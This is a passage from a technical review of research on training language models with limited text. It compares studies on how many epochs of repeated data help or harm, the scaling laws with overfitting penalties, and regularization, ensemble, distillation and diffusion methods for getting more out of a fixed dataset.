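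From this the researchers conclude that a developer can get eight times as many useful tokens by doubling a dataset with code and then training on it for four epochs. Their own formula gives 7.4 times as many. The doubling is less well supported than the result on repetition, because the 2.8-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 22.0 to 20.1 when half the training data was code, again excluding the bAbI benchmark.

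Adding code could not double the whole stock of text. Public code amounted to at most about 5 trillion tokens in the 2022 forecast, compared with 102 trillion tokens of filtered web text in the 2024 forecast. Code could extend a dataset of a few trillion tokens, but it would add only about 5% to the stock.

Text that developers normally filter out was another possible source. Muennighoff and colleagues tested two common filters on a version of C4 with 178 billion tokens. One uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a document. They measured it with a small model trained on Wikipedia, kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity, and trained on almost two passes through that text, for a total of 84 billion tokens. The average score of the 4.2-billion-parameter model rose from 22.2 to 25.3, even though it trained on less unique text. The smaller model's score barely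 changed.

The other filter, deduplication, removed every document that shared a run of 100 characters with another. This left only 21 billion tokens. After four epochs on them, the 4.2-billion-parameter model scored 20.5, lower than without the filter. More than half of the drop came from a single set of yes-or-no questions, so the drop is weak evidence that deduplication hurts. On the noisier OSCAR collection, both filters helped. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend keeping strict filters for noisy data, so relaxing them yields useful extra text mainly in collections that have already been cleaned.

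### Two studies that found more harm

Earlier work had suggested that repeating data could seriously harm a model. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic on 100 billion tokens each. In their main series, 90% of the tokens were fresh and 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. When that sample was 0.1% of the training tokens and was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as one with 340 to 400 million.

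The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a large sample repeated a few times is too much for the model to memorise, while a tiny sample repeated thousands of times takes up little of its capacity. Between these extremes, the model can memorise the sample but uses much of its capacity to do so. In their rough example, an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a model half its size has a loss of about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of zero. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its training data and does no better than the smaller one on the rest, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Training can therefore favour memorising even though it makes the model worse on new text.

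Repetition hurt some abilities far more than it hurt the overall loss. With 3% of the tokens repeated at the most harmful frequency, the model's loss on new text matched that of a model at most 15% smaller. When tested on continuing a passage that had already appeared several times, it did only as well as a model a third of its size. The researchers linked this to damage in induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

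In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023), Xue, Fu and colleagues repeated whole datasets many more times than Muennighoff and colleagues did. They trained T5 models, which learn by filling in missing stretches of text, on 34 billion tokens of C4 once, 537 million tokens 64 times, or 134 million tokens 256 times, so the total number of training tokens was the same. The smallest model filled in 64.6% of the missing tokens correctly after one pass over the largest dataset and 61.7% after 256 passes over the smallest.

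Repetition hurt larger models more. The largest, with about 3 billion parameters, did worse on 134 million unique tokens than the next size down did on 537 million, despite using more compute. To find out why, Xue and colleagues varied the number of parameters while holding compute steady, and then did the reverse. Overfitting increased with the number of parameters, and extra compute alone had no clear effect. Better text did not help, since repeating a sample of Wikipedia led to about the same decline as repeating a sample of C4.

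| | Muennighoff and colleagues | Hernandez and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | whole dataset | small random sample, alongside fresh text | whole dataset |
| Passes in the main comparison | 4 | 100 | 64 and 256 |
| Model | 8.7 billion parameters | 800 million | up to about 3 billion |
| Unique tokens in the repeated text, per parameter | 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 for the largest model on the smallest dataset |
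| Result | loss 0.5% higher | equivalent to halving the model | clear overfitting, worse in larger models |

Most of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from differences in the number of passes, and they broadly agree where those numbers are similar. Hernandez and colleagues found little damage when the model was trained on the sample only a few times, and Muennighoff and colleagues' models failed at 44 epochs.

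The harm from repetition also depends on how much unique text there is relative to the model's size. A model with 20 parameters per unique token can memorise the text far more easily than one with five unique tokens per parameter. Xue and colleagues found that 256 passes over 134 million tokens caused severe overfitting, while 256 passes over 537 million did not, although training on the larger dataset also used larger batches. They expected repetition to do less harm in more realistic cases, such as ten passes over a trillion tokens.

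Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated a more worrying trend, which suggests that seeing part of the text only twice could significantly harm a model the size of GPT-3. But the trend is for a model trained on only 100 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, and they expected the harm to be milder with longer training. Their results are more relevant to developers who repeat a favoured source, such as Wikipedia, much more often than the rest. The formula for effective data does not cover that practice, because Muennighoff and colleagues always repeated all the data equally.

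The studies also differed in their use of dropout, which switches off a random share of the model's internal signals at each training step and makes memorising harder. Muennighoff and colleagues used it throughout, switching off a tenth of the signals, while Xue and colleagues left it out by default. When Xue and colleagues added it, their smallest model recovered 1.2 of the roughly 3 points it had lost to repetition. They also point out that the developers of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla trained without dropout. Developers who do the same may get less from each extra epoch than an R\* of 15 implies.

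## When repetition stops helping and begins to harm

Under the effective-data formula, extra epochs can never make a model worse, but some of the 2023 runs did get worse. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that developers could prevent this with regularization (techniques that reduce memorising) or, in the extreme case, by removing surplus parameters.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, point out that no effective-data formula of this kind can predict a higher loss after several epochs than after one epoch on the same text, because these formulas never give a repeated token a negative value. They were able to compare 80 repeated runs with single-epoch runs on the same amount of text. The loss was higher in 21 of the repeated runs, all of which used eight or 16 epochs and had little unique text for the size of the model. No choice of constants can make an effective-data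 formula fit those 21 runs.

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found the same problem with a much smaller dataset, 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. The held-out loss rose after a certain number of epochs, an increase that the earlier formulas could not reproduce.

### Adding a penalty for overfitting

In May 2026, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues at Cornell University proposed in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* a scaling law in which repeating data can harm a model. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, for up to 16 epochs. The runs with repetition used only models of 25 to 500 million parameters and at most 800 million unique tokens.

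The researchers fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the loss of each repeated run as if all its tokens were fresh. The gap between the measured loss and this prediction is the cost of repetition. Each extra epoch cost more than the one before, and the cost was higher for larger models and smaller datasets. The simplest law they propose is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

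where R is again the number of epochs minus one. The third term counts repeated tokens as fully fresh. The last term is the overfitting penalty, and its constant P came out at 0.023. Repetition therefore lowers the loss through one term and raises it through the other.

With the published constants, a model of 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens gives the following values, each rounded separately:

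| Epochs | Text penalty, counting repeats as fresh | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The loss is lowest at about eight epochs, and after 16 it has risen back to its level after four. The dataset is very small for the model, with less than one unique token per parameter.

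Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a version with four constants, in which the penalty grows as R^1.68 and depends on N and U separately instead of on their ratio. In this example, it gives a penalty of 0.135 at eight epochs instead of 0.20. The effective-data formula accounts for 58% of the variation in loss among their repeated runs, the simplest penalty for 95%, and the four-constant version for 99%. The researchers then refitted all the laws to the 2023 runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, including many that the 2023 analysis had left out. The penalty laws again did better, but by a smaller margin, accounting for 94% to 96% of the variation, against 87% for the best effective-data fit.

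### Training the best run under each law

A law can fit past runs well and still lead to poor choices for the next one. To test for this, Lovelace and colleagues fixed the amounts of unique text and compute, used each law to calculate the best model size and number of epochs, and trained models with those settings. They report perplexity, which here is e raised to the power of the held-out loss.

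| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla law | Effective-data law | Four-constant penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 FLOP | 280 million parameters, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500 million, 1 × 10^19 FLOP | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 FLOP | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

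The two rows for 500 million tokens show that a developer who followed the Chinchilla law or the effective-data law would have spent twice the compute and ended up with a worse model. Only a developer who followed the penalty law would have gotten a lower loss from the extra compute, using a model nearly twice as large as any in the runs used to fit that law.

The penalty law's models also had the best average score across 19 language tasks in all three settings. But that average got slightly worse when the compute doubled, even though perplexity improved. Each cell in the table comes from a single run, so small differences could be noise. The gap in the last row is too wide to be noise, because it amounts to a difference of 0.14 in loss.

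### Why the 2023 study favoured small models

This advice contradicts the 2023 study, which recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants in the 2023 formula. Muennighoff and colleagues took these constants from a fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' results on C4 rather than fitting them to their own models. But the two groups prepared the text differently and used different tokenizers and training code.

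The borrowed constants explain only 71% of the variation among the 2023 study's 29 single-epoch runs. No data repeats in those runs, so a Chinchilla law should fit them almost perfectly, and with refitted constants it explains 99% of the variation. The rule that surplus parameters lose value had been compensating for the borrowed constants' poor fit. Once Lovelace and colleagues corrected these constants, the decay constant for surplus parameters rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which means that surplus parameters lose almost no value. For 25 billion unique tokens, the corrected law favours larger models than the Chinchilla law does, whereas the original favoured smaller ones. The 2023 finding that surplus parameters lose value three times as fast as repeated tokens therefore looks like a product of the borrowed constants.

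In the 2023 study's direct test on 25 billion unique tokens, the smaller of the two models did better, a result that doesn't depend on any fit. With the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the 2023 runs, the four-constant penalty law predicts a loss for the larger model that is lower by less than 0.01. The two models were probably too similar to decide between the laws.

### Measuring repeated tokens against fresh ones

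In a September 2026 paper, Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated tokens without relying on a law fitted to repeated runs. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, on web pages from Common Crawl, using 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and one to 16 epochs. Each repeated run can be compared with two single-epoch runs of the same model size. The first uses the same unique text and shows whether the extra epochs helped. The second uses an equal number of fresh tokens and shows how much repeating text hurt.

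They define the value of a repeated token as

value = (fresh tokens that give the same loss − U) / (D − U)

so a value of 1 means that repeats are as good as fresh text, and 0 means that they are worthless. In one run, a model of 59 million parameters went through 25 billion tokens twice. It reached the loss that 46.2 billion fresh tokens would have given, so the 25 billion repeated tokens were worth 21.2 billion fresh ones, a value of 0.85.

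That figure is imprecise. The researchers measure loss in bits per byte, which uses base-2 logarithms and averages over bytes of text instead of tokens. At four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.028 in the units used so far. The run above finished with a loss of 1.0308, compared with 1.0296 for 50 billion fresh tokens. A shift of 0.002, the smallest difference the researchers treat as real, could put the value of the second epoch anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

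In the main set of runs, tokens repeated in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh tokens at every training length. Additional epochs were worth less, and the decline was fastest in short runs. At five training tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeated tokens fell from about 0.9 with two epochs to zero or below with eight, but at 300 tokens per parameter it was still about 0.65 with eight.

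### The critical epoch count and the cost of repetition

The critical epoch count is the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. Chai and Xiong found that it follows

critical epoch count ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

and hardly depends on model size. At the Chinchilla ratio the formula gives 5.5 epochs, slightly above the measured values, which lie between 4.0 and 5.3 for runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter, the measured values are 10 to 12. The count rises with longer training because the cost of repeating shrinks quickly as each parameter gets more unique text, while the benefit of fresh text that the developer forgoes shrinks more slowly.

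They found an even simpler pattern in the excess loss, the amount by which a repeated run ends above a run on equally many fresh tokens:

excess loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (epochs − 1) × N/U

The formula accounts for 96% of the variation among the 113 runs whose excess was large enough to measure. Its z is the same quantity that Lovelace and colleagues multiply by P, and its exponent is close to 1, so the two groups found nearly the same penalty using different training data and methods.

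The size of the penalty varies widely between studies. In the same units, the penalty per unit of z is about 0.056 in Chai and Xiong's runs, 0.023 in those of Lovelace and colleagues, and only 0.003 when Lovelace and colleagues fit their simplest law to the 2023 runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. Regularization may explain much of the difference. Chai and Xiong used none, Lovelace and colleagues used a standard amount of weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero), and Muennighoff and colleagues used dropout. The choice of web text seems to matter far less, since switching from FineWeb to a more strictly filtered educational subset changed P by only 5%.

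The harm from repetition also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. In a small comparison by Chai and Xiong, repeating data for four epochs raised loss by 0.011 bits per byte with Muon, the optimizer in their main runs, and by 0.005 with the older AdamW. With both optimizers, loss had risen steeply by 32 epochs.

Two runs with the same model size, unique text and number of epochs can still reach very different losses. When Chai and Xiong trained on each portion of the data many times in a row before moving to the next, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they went through the whole dataset once per epoch. Reshuffling the portions within each epoch made almost no difference. The kind of text also matters. After 16 epochs, a model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its best loss, while one trained on books had not got worse.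 Code has less varied tokens than prose, and in general the less varied sources tolerated less repetition.

### Why studies disagreed about model size

Xue and colleagues found that repetition hurts larger models more, but other experiments show no such trend or the opposite one. In the formula for excess loss, model size enters only through z, so whether repetition hurts larger models more depends on what the experimenter holds constant as the model grows.

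If the amount of unique text stays the same, z grows in proportion to model size. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion tokens. The loss was lowest at 15.3 epochs for the model with 127 million parameters, 7.9 for 252 million, 5.8 for 511 million, 4.1 for 1 billion and 3.6 for 2 billion. For models with 59 million parameters or fewer, the loss did not clearly rise even after 64 epochs.

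If the unique text grows with the model, z stays nearly constant. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In a third experiment, with 20 training tokens per parameter and half of them from repeated text, the harm from heavy repetition fell by about a third between 45 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers attribute this to embeddings, the parameters that represent individual tokens. Embeddings count toward z and make up a larger share of a small model.

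The formula also explains why two earlier groups of researchers found marked harm from repetition and a third found almost none. Four epochs near the Chinchilla ratio give a z of about 0.6 and an excess loss of about 0.01 bits per byte, which matches the small harm that Muennighoff and colleagues measured. In contrast, z is about 800 for the sample that Hernandez and colleagues repeated 100 times, and more than 5,000 for the largest model that Xue and colleagues trained on their smallest dataset. The formula cannot predict the amount of damage in these two cases, because both values lie far outside the range of the fit and text repeated alongside fresh text does less harm than its own z suggests.

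Larger models also tolerated less repetition under other kinds of training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that larger models did best with fewer epochs when the amount of text was fixed, even with regularization tuned for each size. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a passage, for up to 1,000 epochs. Larger models began to overfit earlier, and more unique text delayed the onset. They also found that scores on tests of ability usually start to fall much later than held-out loss starts to rise. A repetition limit based on loss may therefore be reached before users would notice a worse model.

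Researchers still disagree about how the length of training affects the value of a repeated token. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used models of 14 to 600 million parameters to fit a law in which this value depends on model size, tokens per parameter and the amount of repetition. Chai and Xiong report that the value falls under this law as tokens per parameter increase, but rises in their own measurements. They argue that inferring the value from a fitted law magnifies small errors, because the loss curve is nearly flat in long runs. But when they tried that method on their own runs, the trend disappeared instead of reversing, so this explains only part of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay for every run, and the two groups may simply have measured different training regimes.

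### Dividing compute between parameters and epochs

A developer with a fixed stock of text and growing compute can enlarge the model, train for more epochs, or do both. Muennighoff and colleagues advise doing both, with epochs growing slightly faster than model size. Chai and Xiong advise growing both at about the same rate, roughly as the square root of compute, which keeps the run at 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter. Under their fitted law, this lowers the loss only up to a point. With 500 million unique tokens, that point is 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, which is about the critical epoch count. Beyond it, additional compute makes the model worse however it is split between parameters and epochs, within the range they tested.

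Lovelace and colleagues advise larger models and fewer epochs. Under their law, the best number of epochs falls past a certain amount of compute, while the best model size keeps growing. Their experiments show that loss can keep falling past the minimum that Chai and Xiong describe. With the same 500 million unique tokens and about eight times the compute of that minimum, their 2.2-billion-parameter model did better than any of their smaller ones. It saw 0.7 training tokens per parameter, while Chai and Xiong's range starts at 5. Chai and Xiong say that further gains would have to come from models below 5 tokens per parameter.

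The three recommendations are therefore closer than they appear. While compute is modest relative to the text, model size and epochs should grow together, and how compute is split between them hardly matters. Chai and Xiong calculate that a developer who ignored the harm from repetition would choose a model up to a fifth too small, which would raise loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte. Past about five epochs, the split matters a great deal. In tests by Lovelace and colleagues on 500 million tokens, the gap in loss between following Chinchilla and following the penalty law was 0.025 at the lower compute budget and 0.14 at twice that budget. Extra compute should then go into a larger model trained for fewer epochs.

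### An extrapolation to a trillion parameters

The models in these experiments are tiny by the standards of current developers. Suppose a developer trained 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion unique tokens for four epochs. This is far outside the fitted range, since the model is about 2,800 times as large as the biggest one behind the formula for excess loss. The formula gives

z = 3 × (1 trillion / 20 trillion) = 0.15

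excess loss ≈ 0.0203 × 0.15^1.07 ≈ 0.003 bits per byte

or about 0.007 in ordinary units. For comparison, the original Chinchilla constants imply that going from 20 trillion to 80 trillion fresh tokens would lower the loss by about 0.025. By this estimate, four epochs would capture most of the gain that fresh text would bring.

The simplest form of the laws of Lovelace and colleagues gives a penalty of 0.0035, which is negligible. For the same case, their four-constant form gives 0.12, several times the whole benefit of the extra training, so a single epoch would be better. The results differ so much because only the simplest form depends solely on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. In the four-constant form, making both the model and the dataset a thousand times larger raises the penalty about thirtyfold, even though the ratio is unchanged.

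The smaller figures are more believable, even though the four-constant form fits the small runs best. When Chai and Xiong enlarged the model and its web text together by a factor of about 50, the best number of epochs barely moved. It should have dropped if repetition became as much more harmful with scale as the larger figures imply. But a factor of 50 is far smaller than 2,800, and Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm that their exponents hold for the largest models.

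### The forecast's multiplier of 3 to 5

Villalobos and colleagues use a range for repetition with a middle value of about 3.9, and their forecast implies about five unique tokens per parameter at full use.

Chai and Xiong trained small models at similar ratios. For four of the sizes that they trained repeatedly on 1 billion tokens, they also trained a model once on 4 billion fresh tokens. They draw a curve through the two single-epoch results for each size and use it to convert repeated runs into fresh tokens. They report the conversion for two and four epochs, and extending it to their longer runs gives the most that repetition achieved:

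| Model | Unique tokens per parameter | Multiplier after 4 epochs | Highest multiplier reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 million parameters | 17 | 3.4 | 7.3, after 32 epochs |
| 252 million | 4 | 3.2 | 3.7, after 8 epochs |
| 511 million | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2, after 8 epochs |
| 1 billion | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8, after 4 epochs |

The row for 511 million parameters is probably a little high, because that model's single-epoch run did unusually badly and made repetition look better.

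At four unique tokens per parameter, the closest match to the forecast, repetition multiplied the effective size of the dataset by 3.2 after four epochs and by at most 3.7 with more repetition. This supports the low end of the forecasters' range, but their middle value of 3.9 is slightly high. Using 3.2 instead would bring the date of full use forward by less than three months. These models were trained without regularization, so the multiplier may be higher for a well-tuned run.

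A multiplier of 5 requires more unique text per parameter than a model at the Chinchilla ratio has at full use. The smallest model in the table reached 5 after eight epochs, with 17 unique tokens per parameter. The formula for the critical epoch count gives a similar condition. At that count, repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, so the multiplier is 1 + (critical epoch count − 1)/2. The multiplier is 5 when the critical count is nine epochs, which requires about 150 training tokens per parameter.

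Many developers train for longer than that. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compiled the token counts of 257 published base models, and the median dense model with 10 to 100 billion parameters had 210 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the critical epoch count is almost ten and the multiplier is about 5.4, so the upper end of the forecasters' range is plausible for overtrained models if Chai and Xiong, rather than Qin and colleagues, are right about how the value of repeated data changes with longer training.

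The multiplier shrinks when developers respond to a shortage by undertraining. The forecasters estimated that undertraining would allow three to six more years of progress, but they held the effective stock constant as the model grew. A model five times larger than the one in their forecast would have only one unique token per parameter, and the highest multiplier in the table at that ratio is 2.8. The effective stock would be about a quarter smaller than at the original model's ratio, so undertraining would probably yield less progress than the forecasters estimated.

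## Training methods that let the same text be used more often

How many epochs a model can usefully train on the same text depends partly on the training method. The overfitting penalty varied almost twentyfold between the studies compared above and was smallest in the runs that used dropout. Since 2025, several groups have changed the training method to see how much more a model can learn from a fixed amount of text when compute is plentiful.

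### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, by the parameter's value times the learning rate (which sets the size of the steps) times a setting, λ. A parameter keeps its size only if updates from the text keep pushing it in the same direction, so decay limits parameters that serve only to memorise a few passages. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trace the usual λ of 0.1 to GPT-3.

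For *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace and colleagues trained models at four settings and fitted their simplest penalty law to each:

| λ | Overfitting constant P | Loss floor E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising the weight decay λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the overfitting constant by about 70%, but it also raises the loss in single-epoch training. For a model of 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million unique tokens, the published constants give a loss of 3.07 before the overfitting penalty and 3.27 after it when λ is 0.1. When λ is 1.0, they give 3.16 and 3.22. The stronger decay therefore raises the loss before the penalty by 0.09 but reduces the penalty by 0.14. This reduction grows with every repetition and with the number of parameters per unique token,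 so the best λ rises as text gets scarcer.

For 250 million unique tokens, the researchers' four-constant law has strong decay overtaking the usual setting at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP. To check this, they trained the model size and number of epochs that the law gave as best for each setting, and measured perplexity:

| Unique tokens and compute | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 3 × 10^18 FLOP | 350 million parameters, 6 epochs: 23.38 | 350 million, 6 epochs: 22.93 |
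| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 FLOP | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.91 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 21.66 |
| 250 million, 1 × 10^19 FLOP | 3 billion, 2 epochs: 23.13 | 1 billion, 6 epochs: 20.34 |
| 500 million, 1 × 10^19 FLOP | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.52 | 830 million, 4 epochs: 18.75 |
| 500 million, 3 × 10^19 FLOP | 5 billion, 2 epochs: 18.16 | 2.5 billion, 4 epochs: 16.63 |

With 250 million training tokens, doubling the compute from 5 × 10^18 FLOP made the model slightly worse under the usual weight decay and clearly better under strong weight decay. Strong decay also changed the best use of the doubled compute from a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs to a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six. The advice to prefer larger models and fewer epochs therefore applies mostly to weakly regularized training.

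Kim and colleagues at Stanford also found that the best λ rises with model size when the amount of text is fixed. On 200 million tokens, it was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, over 30 times the usual value, for one with 1.4 billion. These values aren't directly comparable with those of Lovelace and colleagues, because Kim's group used learning rates five to 15 times higher, which strengthens the decay in proportion. Under the usual recipe, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. With λ tuned for each size, loss kept falling as models grew, and the largest model did as well as the usual recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. The usual recipe could already repeat its text as often as was useful, so this gain is in addition to the gain from ordinary repetition.

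Stronger weight decay also raises R\*, the constant behind the forecasters' multiplier. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the effective-data formula to their runs, R\* was 7.8 with λ at 0.1 and 14.0 with λ at 1.0, close to the 15.4 that Muennighoff and colleagues got with dropout. According to the formula, this increase raises the value of four epochs only from 3.5 to 3.7 times the unique text, but it raises the limit, however often the text is repeated, from about 9 times to 15. Regularization therefore matters mainly after the first few epochs. The 7.8 is a rough estimate, because the formula fits the weakly regularized runs badly.

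Strong weight decay would probably be a mistake at the forecast's point of full use. With about five unique tokens per parameter and four epochs, the total overfitting penalty is 0.014 under the simplest penalty law. Setting λ to 1.0 would reduce that penalty by 0.010 but raise the loss floor by 0.21. The floors are extrapolated from models of at most 1.1 billion parameters and could be quite inaccurate, but the estimated increase is about twenty times the reduction.

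### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions the developer averages. Kim and colleagues trained the members on the same text, in different orders and from different random starting parameters. They cite a theory that this helps because a text often has several features that would each be enough to make a prediction, and a single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones. Consistent with this, the ensemble worked best when its members were somewhat overfitted, with twice the epochs and half the weight decay that worked best for a single model.

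The group set no limit on compute, so it also estimated the loss that each method would approach with unlimited parameters or unlimited members:

| Method, on 200 million tokens | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe, best size and epochs | 3.75 | measured |
| One model of 300 million parameters, tuned decay | 3.57 | measured |
| One model of unlimited size, tuned decay | 3.43 | extrapolated |
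| Eight models of 300 million parameters | 3.32 | measured |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | extrapolated |

The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the last of these losses. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble the group actually trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. If each model trained for the group's usual 16 epochs, that ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, about 11,000 times as much compute as a Chinchilla-optimal single pass over the same 200 million tokens.

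The researchers repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Loss fell at nearly the same rate under every method as the dataset grew, so they expect the saving to hold for larger datasets. But an eightfold range of dataset sizes is weak evidence for that, since the forecast's 102 trillion unique tokens are more than 60,000 times the largest dataset they used.

An ensemble of eight also takes eight times as much computation to produce each answer. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of existing ones, avoids most of that extra computation. Kim and colleagues had the eight-model ensemble write text without a prompt, mixed this text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. Its loss was 3.36, which keeps 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A student trained the same way on the output of one 300-million-parameter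 model did better than its teacher and roughly matched the 3.43 in the table. The researchers think the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start. The original text has to stay in the mixture, since other studies have found that models trained on model output can degrade.

In its largest test, the group continued training Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one copy trained on all 73 billion. The researchers call this a 17.5-fold data saving. Part of the saving comes from better tuning, however. The run on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings, and on the smaller dataset a smaller batch size alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Stronger weight decay did not help in this test.

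### Hiding different words on each pass

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a second pass over a text repeats the same prediction tasks. A masked diffusion model instead learns to predict hidden tokens from the visible tokens on both sides. For each passage, the training program draws a number r between 0 and 1 and hides roughly that fraction of the tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* explains that the loss is divided by r to compensate for the varying number of hidden tokens. The next pass hides a different set of tokens. A passage of L tokens can be masked in 2^L ways, compared with the L prefixes available to an ordinary model, so a masked diffusion model rarely repeats the same prediction task.

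In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models did best at 50 epochs and the diffusion models at 500. The fitted R\* for diffusion was about 500, which means that training for 100 epochs is worth about as much as training once on 91 times as much unique text. Both kinds of model used a λ of 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues estimate that the best λ for autoregressive models on 100 million tokens is 3.0 once compute passes 3 × 10^18 FLOP, so the comparison probably overstates diffusion's advantage.

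Ni and colleagues worked at a larger scale in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. Trained on 96 billion tokens including repeats, a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model with 1.5 billion unique tokens, and it was still improving. They base their claim of a more than threefold data saving on this result. After 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens, a diffusion model scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, against 41% for the ordinary model. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the diffusion model scored 33% and the ordinary model 29%. In their longest runs, they trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on coding tests.

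Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training compute as ordinary ones to reach their best performance. They can also take 16 to 4,700 times as many operations to write an answer, depending on its length, though the hardware can do many of these in parallel. A small comparison, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), found that diffusion training took only 4.7% longer for the same number of steps. The two results are compatible because a step takes about as much compute in either method, but diffusion needs many more steps. Diffusion training hides only half the tokens on average, so each pass gives the model about half as many predictions to learn from.

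Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested whether ordinary models would do as well with better regularization. They trained models of 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged the scores on six language tests:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, λ = 0.1 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary, with random input tokens hidden | 48.0 |
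| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Ordinary, λ = 0.5 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3 |

Hiding tokens in the input of an ordinary model gave nearly all the benefit of diffusion, and plain dropout gave more than three times as much. But the same amount of dropout in the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, stopped the held-out loss from rising but barely improved the test scores.

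Ni and colleagues had tried both hiding input tokens and dropout in ordinary models, and neither closed the gap to diffusion. Their results may differ from those of Gao and colleagues because their text was scarcer. They trained on one unique token per parameter, while Gao and colleagues trained on five, the ratio that the forecast implies at full use. Diffusion may therefore be worth the extra computation only when text is extremely scarce relative to the model's size, as it can be for a rare programming language or for clinical records.

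### Rewriting the text between passes

A developer can also make later passes differ by having a model rephrase each document. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that this has worked well for ordinary models, but they object that it requires an elaborate process designed by experts and may improve some abilities more than others. Rephrasing takes much less compute than diffusion. A rewriter as large as the model being trained adds about a third to the compute for each pass, because generating a token doesn't involve updating the parameters.

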